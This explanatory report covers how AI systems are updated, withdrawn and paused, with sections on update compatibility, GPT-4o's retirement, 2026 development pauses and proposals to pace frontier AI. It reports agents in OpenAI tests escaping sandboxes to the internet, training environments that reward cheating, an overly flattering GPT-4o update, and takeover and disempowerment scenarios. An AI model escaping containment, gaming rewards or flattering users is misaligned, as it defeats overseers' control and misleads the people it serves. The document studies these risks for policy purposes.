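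The plan for updating Fibresolve, an AI program that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a scarring of the lungs), combined both kinds of comparison. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version had to reach the accuracy targets set for the original device, but for subgroups of patients, the developers checked that it was not inferior to the prior version. If every later update were tested this way, accuracy for a small subgroup could fall slightly each time while overall accuracy still met the original targets.

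These plans are optional and still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. The plans let a manufacturer update a device sooner than a new application would, so they do not slow AI down. In return for the faster updates, the FDA learns in advance what will change and what would count as failure.

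The approach would be hard to extend to a general AI model. Planned changes must keep a device within its intended use, and the FDA advises manufacturers to propose only a few changes, each specific enough to test. The developer of a general model often cannot predict what the next version will be able to do, and users decide what the model is for.

### Many services or one agent?

Staged replacement would be much easier if advanced AI consisted of many narrow systems. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that it could. He imagined a large collection of services, each doing a limited job, such as translating a text or checking a design for faults. Some services would develop new ones. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, but none would need lasting goals of its own or control over the others. People could test, compare and replace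 each service separately, and would decide which improvements to adopt.

His argument usefully separates ability from agency. A system can design an excellent bridge without wanting the bridge to exist, and if it has no plans beyond the current drawing, it has little reason to resist replacement. Medical AI already works somewhat like this. A program that reads lung scans does one job, and its maker can replace it without disrupting the rest of the hospital.

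Companies have a commercial incentive to build general agents. Somebody has to divide a large job among the services, pass results between them and notice when the plan no longer makes sense. If people do this, they limit the speed of the whole system, so companies save time and money by giving the coordination to an AI as well. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would also be more capable, because a system that chooses its own actions can seek out the information and practice it needs. The market has so far moved towards general agents. Companies sell agents that work alone for hours and use one general model for programming, research and correspondence.

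Present-day agents still use services of the kind Drexler described, such as search engines, calculators, filters and other models, and developers can replace each of these separately. But developers have not divided the part that plans. A planner connected to enough narrow services can do whatever a general agent can, so the number of separate parts is a poor measure of the danger unless people also limit what the planner may use the others for.

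A company can keep some of that separation at modest cost, for example by having one system propose payments and a different, simpler one approve them. Keeping it everywhere would cost more, and a competitor who merged the parts might offer a faster product. Rules that approve AI for a stated use, however, encourage companies to keep systems separate. Under the FDA's system, the maker of a program that reads lung scans cannot use an update to turn it into a general-purpose medical program, and a narrow program is easier to get approved.

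## Do people cope better when AI changes in small steps?

A change that is small for engineers can be large for the people who use the system. Suppose an accountant has worked with the same AI for a year. She knows that it reads printed invoices well but often misreads handwritten ones, so she checks only the handwritten ones. If a new version is more accurate overall but misreads some printed invoices, she will miss those errors until she learns where to look for them.

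Smaller changes to an AI should leave people with less to relearn each time. But they would have to relearn more often, and they might not notice that the AI had changed.

### How a better AI can make a team worse

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. People recruited online judged which objects on a simulated production line were defective, with advice from an AI. They could accept the advice or check the object themselves, which took longer, and with experience they could learn which objects the AI got wrong. An update then made the AI more accurate, but the person and the AI together could still do worse than before if the new version failed on objects that the old one had judged correctly.

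To measure the problem, Bansal and colleagues defined the compatibility of an update:

C = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. The new one gets 930 right but fails on 40 that the old one got right. Both versions get the same 860 cases right, so compatibility is 860/900, or 95.6%.

The AI now makes 70 errors instead of 100, but 40 of them are in places where users had stopped checking. Suppose users check exactly the 100 cases that the old version got wrong, and catch a share *k* of the errors there. With the old version, 100·(1 − *k*) errors get through. With the new one, until users change their habits, the number is:

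30·(1 − k) + 40

The update helps users who catch no errors, because the number they miss falls from 100 to 70. For users who caught 90% of the old version's errors, the number missed rises from 10 to 43. Anyone who caught more than about 43% of the old version's errors misses more after the update, and the increase is largest for those who knew the old version best.

Bansal and colleagues also examined three high-stakes classification tasks and found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates. Developers can improve compatibility by penalising a new version more heavily for errors on cases the old one got right. This may lower accuracy, so they have to decide how much accuracy to give up to keep users' experience with the old version useful.

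### What changes between language models

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured how often a newer language model fails on something its predecessor got right. In one example, an older model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey. The table shows results for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, with compatibility calculated from the paper's counts.

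| Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Old model's correct answers | Of these, wrong after the update | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 | 97.4% |
| MATH (harder maths) | +7.5 | 3,437 | 180 | 94.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 | 125 | 15 | 88.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.8 | 296 | 40 | 86.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 | 70.7% |

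The new model did better on every test, but it failed about one in eight of the HumanEval tasks that Qwen2.5 could do, so a programmer who had stopped checking those tasks would have received some broken code. The multiple-choice result probably exaggerates the problem. The old model got only about 42% of those questions right, so some of its correct answers were presumably lucky guesses.

An update that developers consider minor can be very disruptive. Sheng and Lu classify the step from Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 as a minor update and the step from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 as a new generation. On the harder maths test, the minor update raised accuracy by 1.8 points, but Mistral v0.3 got 248 of the 449 questions that v0.2 had answered correctly wrong (55%). The new generation raised accuracy by 32 points and lost 115 of 650 correct answers (18%). On HumanEval, the two updates lost about the same share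 of correct answers. Replacing an AI in small steps therefore helps users only if developers judge the size of a step by how much it changes for users.

Users also can't rely on their sense of which tasks are difficult. On multiple-choice tests, the old model's least confident answers were the most likely to go wrong after an update. This pattern almost disappeared on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, so people who checked only the tasks that used to be hard would miss many of the new failures.

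One possible remedy is to keep the old model and send it the requests the new one seems most likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests in three cases. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one case and did not improve in the other two, because the old model failed on some requests that the new one would have handled correctly. All the models they studied were small, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

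Changing a single component can cause the same trouble. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies whether any individual queries get worse results after developers replace only the retriever, the part of a system that searches for documents.

### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, first abruptly and then with notice. The model had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025 (Wu, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). After users protested, OpenAI brought it back, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement (TechBriefly, *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month*, 2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13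 February, 15 days later.

The first withdrawal disrupted people's work. Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their working methods around its responses. They lost the benefit of this effort without warning. OpenAI (2026) said it restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move important uses, such as creative work, and preferred its warmth and conversational style.

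Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, analysed 668,063 Reddit posts. Around the release of GPT-5, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the positive share fell by 3.5. GPT-5.1 partly reversed this. People do not always dislike a large change, however. When Anthropic released Claude 4 together with wider access to its programming tool, Claude Code, the share of negative posts fell by 10.5 points. Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend keeping established models available during a transition where possible. The posts show how Reddit users felt, but they are weak evidence of how well anyone worked with the new models.

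Notice was not enough to make the second withdrawal calmer than the first. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts and found that posting peaked around the announced retirement in February, not the abrupt removal in August. This does not show that notice made things worse, because by February the movement was already organised and this time the model was not coming back.

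Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship with it, and 28% said nothing else was an adequate replacement. Only 2.3% of all the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives or ways of moving to them. The six months between the two withdrawals gave people time to rebuild their working methods, but the reasons they gave suggest that more time doesn't help someone who wants that particular model. It may even strengthen their attachment. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model designed to be emotionally attentive can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, which would make it harder to replace if it proved unsafe.

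OpenAI justified the final retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not say which users it had counted. If it meant all users, the figure understates demand, because most of them could no longer choose the model. For example, if only the one user in 20 who paid for ChatGPT could choose GPT-4o, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. A small percentage can also be many people, since 0.1% of 100 million users is 100,000.

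According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, organisations had more time: business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. Later notice periods were also longer for everyone who still had access. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced that o3 would be retired after 90 days and GPT-4.5 after 30.

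### The cost of relearning again and again

Dividing a replacement into smaller updates gives users fewer surprises at once, but every update has a cost of its own. Suppose that replacing an AI introduces 40 new kinds of error. Users learn to avoid one kind per day, and each kind causes a loss of 1 per day until they do. After a single replacement, a kind of error lasts 20 days on average, so the total loss is about 800. If developers divide the change into *n* equal updates and wait for users to catch up after each, the loss is 800/*n*. But each update also costs 50, because the users' company has to retest its instructions and brief its staff. The total is:

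L(n) = 800/n + 50·n

| Number of updates | Loss from unfamiliar errors | Cost of retesting and briefing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 50 | 850 |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| 4 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 8 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| 40 | 20 | 2,000 | 2,020 |

In this calculation, four updates are best, and 40 are much worse than one. The calculation makes small steps look better than they are, because it leaves out any extra errors caused by dividing the change. An intermediate version may fail on tasks that both the first and last versions can do, so users would have to learn about a weakness that soon disappears.

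Small steps also lose their advantage if they come too quickly. If four updates arrive on four consecutive days, users face nearly all 40 kinds of error at once and still have to retest four times. People may also learn more slowly than the example assumes. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants changed their estimates of an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence justified. If an AI changes every few weeks, its users may still be relying on what they learned about an earlier version.

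### Changes that nobody notices

When a change is large, people can at least see that they have something to learn. Suppose a lawyer asks an AI 100 questions a month and recognises every wrong answer. At first it gets an average of 10 wrong, usually give or take about three. If one update doubled the error rate, she would see about 20 wrong answers the next month and probably complain. If ten monthly updates each added one error per 100 questions, she would also end up with about 20, but no month would look much different from the one before.

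People can miss a decline in an AI's performance even when they can compare the old and new versions. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava in a simple computer game. After each of five rounds of corrections, most participants watched the old and updated agents side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

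Some updates improved the agent's play on the board where people had corrected it but made it worse across a range of boards, and others only made it worse. People who saw both agents on the familiar board made the right choice about harmful updates 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. When people instead saw a board on which the two agents' scores differed most, they were right 72.7% of the time. The participants may have been too optimistic because the updates followed their own corrections. But they had an advantage over most users of commercial AI, who seldom see two versions compared.

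This suggests that developers should announce an update with examples of where the new version behaves most differently, especially where it does worse. A list of improvements would leave users as badly prepared as the familiar board did.

Users can't learn from a change if they don't know which model is answering. Wu reports that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. There may be good safety reasons for switching, but a user who gets an unexpected answer can't tell whether the chosen model has changed or a different one answered.

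Gradual change can also happen without proper review. A manager who would demand a full review before letting the online shop's agent do the whole job might approve each new permission without one. A company can prevent this by holding full reviews on fixed dates.

### Choosing the pace

Small steps work best where mistakes appear quickly and do little harm. A programmer whose code fails a test learns about a new weakness in the AI within minutes and can adapt before the next update. In a hospital, a missed diagnosis may take months to be discovered, so staff might never finish learning about one version before another replaced it. The hospital would probably do better with one or two updates a year, each with its own tests and a briefing for staff.

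A single change is also better when mixing old and new is dangerous. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in one night in 1967, because drivers could not switch gradually. Similarly, if several hospitals use an AI to label urgent cases and a new version changes what "urgent" means, they should all switch at the same time.

Sometimes an AI model must be changed too quickly for small steps or long notice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering and agreeable. Waiting 90 days to restore the previous version, so as to give notice, would not have helped users. But if the model had become slightly more flattering every month, OpenAI might have had no obvious point at which to reverse the change.

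Developers can make planned changes in small steps internally and release them to users in larger ones. They can announce a date, show what will change and run both versions side by side for a while, so users can try the new one on their own work before they depend on it. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes one such arrangement, in which organisations can keep selected older models for a limited period while they adapt their work.

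Companies that build their own products on a model can also choose a fixed version, or snapshot, which does not change until they decide to switch. This protects them only if the developer offers a snapshot of the version people use. According to Wu, the newest snapshot of GPT-4o dates from November 2024. Companies that had built on a later version had no snapshot of it to switch to when OpenAI removed that version in February 2026.

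## How much time do the measures buy?

Keeping an older model in service gives its users time to adjust, but its developers can train a successor in the meantime. Switching off deployed systems doesn't stop development either. If every bank and hospital stopped its AI for one night a week, staff would get practice at working without it, but the next model would still arrive on schedule. Only stopping development slows the growth of capability, though shutting down the models that developers use for their own research has some of the same effect because it slows the researchers.

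### What a pause adds

As a worked example, suppose that the time horizon doubles every four months while development runs. Developers stop for a share *f* of the time, and later make up a share *r* of the progress they missed. A level of capability that was due after *D* months then arrives after:

D′ = D / (1 − f·(1 − r))

If development stops for a quarter of the time and developers make up none of the lost time, doubling takes 5.3 months instead of four. The table shows when a level otherwise due in 24 months would arrive.

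| Share of lost progress made up | Arrival (months) | Time gained (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 8.0 |
| A quarter | 29.5 | 5.5 |
| Half | 27.4 | 3.4 |
| Three-quarters | 25.6 | 1.6 |
| All | 24.0 | 0 |

In the middle row, developers stop for nearly seven months in total to gain 3.4 months. ControlAI's five-minute drill every six months would gain 20 minutes in two years, even if it also stopped all research, so its value is as practice.

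Catching up can also make the change more abrupt. If developers stopped for six months and made up all the lost progress in the next two, the time horizon would quadruple in two months instead of eight. The pause would help only people who knew what to prepare for.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their development several times in 2026.

| Company and time | What stopped | How long | What happened next |
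|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | About a month | Repaired environments returned after a new review |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Training resumed; the largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Most training had resumed by 31 August |
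| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Both resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Due to start in January |

None of these pauses stopped all research. During OpenAI's summer pause, smaller training runs continued, and Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products did too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff used the time to cut risky work off from the internet and to monitor more of it. If the new monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

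Anthropic's April freeze dealt with a backlog of practice tasks, which its teams were building faster than reviewers could check. A task that rewards cheating can teach a model to cheat. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use during the freeze and returned them to use only after repairing them. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

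In September OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. Engineers then patched the flaws and tightened network restrictions. The eleven-day pause was long enough for these fixes because the task was specific. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

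Anthropic's latest delay affects pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. No incident prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are joining them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January.

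These pauses gave engineers useful time but everyone else very little. If the time horizon doubles every four months and developers don't catch up after a pause, a six-week stop makes the horizon about 21% shorter on any later date than it would have been, and an 11-day stop makes it 6% shorter. Over the two years that a law might take, the horizon would grow about 50-fold with a six-week stop, compared with 64-fold without one.

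Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks a fixed delay is the wrong measure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes her as saying that pacing means giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. But the companies themselves decide how much time is enough. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or can check when it begins. The article argues that Anthropic did move something, because the company disclosed a delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic released new models in September and November, so its customers saw no pause.

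Holding back a finished model affects the public more directly, because people have longer before they must deal with it, although its developers may already be using it to build the next one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back, and acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow releases.

### Does progress catch up?

A company would probably catch up somewhat after a pause, because chips, data and ideas accumulate in the meantime. Suppose it starts a training run six weeks late but has 10% more computing power by then. A run that would have taken 100 days now takes 91, so the company recovers nine of the 42 days it lost. Better methods could recover more.

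In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out that the same amount of computing produces more capable models over time, because algorithms and data improve. They therefore propose restricting some research as well as large training runs. A pause may even make later training more efficient. For instance, training in Anthropic's repaired environments should waste less effort on broken tasks.

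There is also evidence that some of the loss is permanent. UA.News reports that Amodei expects Anthropic's continuing small-scale research to make up part of the six-week delay, but by no means all of it. OpenAI said its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring also requires about 20% as much computing as the model use it monitors. If total computing stays the same, about 83% of it is left for the monitored work, and this reduction continues after training restarts.

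Nobody can yet estimate *r* reliably. Researchers would have to know how far OpenAI would have got without its pauses, and there is no otherwise identical company that didn't pause to compare it with. The companies' own estimates also come from people with a stake in how much the pauses appear to set them back.

### Making each new model wait

Amodei proposes a different kind of delay, before a new AI model helps to build its successor. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation and Anthropic's first voluntary steps towards them. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. The law Amodei wants would require a wait of 60 to 90 days after a large increase in capability, and regulators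 could extend it. Human researchers would have this time to study the new model.

The time gained depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose it would let researchers work *s* times as fast as its predecessor does. During a wait of *w* days, they continue with the old model and complete work that would have taken *w/s* days with the new one. The wait therefore delays the next model by:

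w·(1 − 1/s)

| How much faster research would go | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.3 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 81 days |

The rule slows development only slightly while AI is a modest help to researchers, and most when AI does most of the research. Amodei compares it to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. Its weakness is that safety work is exempt and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. For example, a project that teaches a model to find its own mistakes could make the model both safer and more capable.

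### Do people use the time?

Toner's idea of "adaptation buffers" gives the most useful account of what a delay is for. A buffer is the time between a clear forecast that an AI ability is coming and the date when it becomes widely available, including to criminals. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner explains that the most advanced AI at any moment remains expensive, while AI with a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid, rapidly gets cheaper. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming computer a couple of years later.

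Governments and companies can therefore lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people with dangerous biological work. They can also keep the most advanced models private, which delays the spread of these abilities for a while. Toner thinks that trying to prevent the spread of these abilities forever would require ever more intrusive surveillance and still fail.

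A development pause lengthens this buffer only if it delays cheap copies of the model more than it delays the warning. Suppose experts warn in January of an ability that a model will acquire in July, and cheap copies follow a year after that. The buffer is 18 months, and a three-month pause before July extends it to 21 if it delays the copies by three months as well. But if nobody recognises the ability until the model exists, the pause delays the warning by three months too, and the buffer remains 12 months. Once the model exists, pausing work on its successor does not stop others from copying what it can already do.

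In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability at a given level of use. They think adaptation is increasingly important because AI development becomes harder to control as more developers take part, and because restrictions also block beneficial uses. Their framework covers ways to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and remedy the damage. If criminals use AI to imitate voices, for example, a bank could stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, call customers back before large transfers and refund those who are still deceived.

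Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview to software defenders was a practical test of this approach. The defenders were supposed to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later said that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends mainly on how many flaws people repaired, because an AI can find flaws much faster than people can fix them.

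Suppose defenders find 1,000 serious flaws at once and programmers can repair 100 a month. After a four-month restriction, 600 flaws are still open. If users take another month to install each repair, they are protected from only 300. Doubling the number of programmers would allow as many repairs as doubling the length of the restriction, without making everyone else wait longer for the model.

A case from OpenAI's September tests shows how such time can go unused. Its agents found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had already corrected the underlying mistake in their source code in February, but nobody knew then that it was a security problem, and they had not released a new version. Users of the released version went without the correction for about seven months and got it only after OpenAI reported the flaw.

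Large companies can do better on their own systems. UA.News reports that Anthropic has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. But many other organisations depend on small teams or volunteers to maintain their software, and a restricted release helps them only if somebody pays for fixing vulnerabilities as well as finding them. Toner's proposals therefore include large programmes to train and support the operators of critical infrastructure. She warns that even this could fail if several threats arrived at once, or if a new technique suddenly made models already in circulation much more dangerous.

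### Stopping alone and stopping together

A developer that stops alone can delay an ability only until a rival reaches it. If a company leads by three months and pauses for six, the ability arrives three months late, and the company ends up three months behind its rival. It has also lost customers and some of its influence over how the industry handles safety.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could gain about six months by pausing alone. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they expect the next developer to catch up within a couple of years.

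This pressure has already changed company policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, had led many people to think the company would pause alone if its safeguards fell short, although the policy had always allowed it to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and under the new policy it would not pause without a significant lead. Its decision to delay pretraining in November shows that it may still slow down voluntarily, even though Amodei considers six weeks a very substantial delay in such a close race.

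In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to buy time because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, but they did not ask for an immediate pause.

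The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics accused the signatories of trying to write rules that would favour their employers, being naive about China and asking Washington to stop work that they could stop themselves. The last objection is weaker than it sounds, because a company may be willing to slow down only if its rivals do, just as a shopkeeper may support a law on Sunday closing but stay open until it passes.

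In September, Amodei's first essay on pacing brought the leaders of rival companies closer together. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours. But *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a republished Axios article, notes that eleven weeks later there were no new laws or real enforcement.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, opposes Amodei's plan because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while small developers cannot. Amodei answers that the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, although he leaves regulators to decide where that begins. Further objections appear in the Chinese edition of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagrees that the industry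 needs to slow down, but a slowdown would reduce his company's chip sales. Competitors who agreed among themselves to slow down could also count as an illegal cartel, which is a good reason to put the slowdown into law.

Others think the proposals are much too modest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Scher and colleagues have drafted one, led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would check that nobody was secretly training larger models. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips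 (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites.

Restrictions like these would be hard to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although inspectors could concentrate on enriched uranium, a physical material that is hard to obtain. Scher and colleagues believe advanced chips can serve a similar purpose. The comparison is strongest for frontier training, which needs thousands of specialised chips. It weakens as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model. The agreement would therefore have to restrict research too, which is much harder to monitor than data centres.

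### Is slower safer?

Some people doubt that slow development would prevent disaster. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. *What if AI is developed only slowly*, a page on the book's website, describes AI that continues to improve after people can no longer keep up, and that gains more and more power. According to the page, once a group of AIs could take the planet's resources, human survival would depend on whether they cared about people, however slowly they had reached that position.

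In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could lead to disaster without a sudden seizure of power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have tended to serve people partly because these systems need people to take part. A government that needs its citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI replaces more and more of that labour, the reason weakens, and people may also have less power to object. Each replacement can look sensible on its own because it saves money or gives better results, so if the change is slow, people may never see a step worth resisting.

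People could use the extra time to change where AI development leads. Amodei argues that the danger depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. Slower development would give researchers longer to learn how to make AI reliably safe. Scher and colleagues also want more time for that research, but they oppose continuing towards superintelligence before the research is finished, and would halt progress for decades if necessary. They disagree with Amodei largely about whether developers can solve the safety problems as they go, which a delay of a few weeks cannot settle.

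OpenAI's leaders have proposed limiting how capable AI becomes as well as how fast it advances. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for a cap on how much more intelligent than humans AI may become, which companies could raise only after proving their safeguards for the next level. This at least addresses the objection that slower progress still leads to the same outcome. The cap would need a measure that everyone trusts. OpenAI has suggested one based on how accurately a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies calculate it differently.

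Gradual disempowerment is harder to address with a technical limit, because it could happen with AI that never exceeds a cap and does exactly what its owners want. Slower change gives voters, workers and officials more chances to object while they still have influence, but they have to decide which powers and skills to keep before they hand over the work. For example, a city that lets AI assess its taxes could retain enough trained assessors to take the job back. Dismissing them over ten years instead of one would make the change slower but no easier to reverse.
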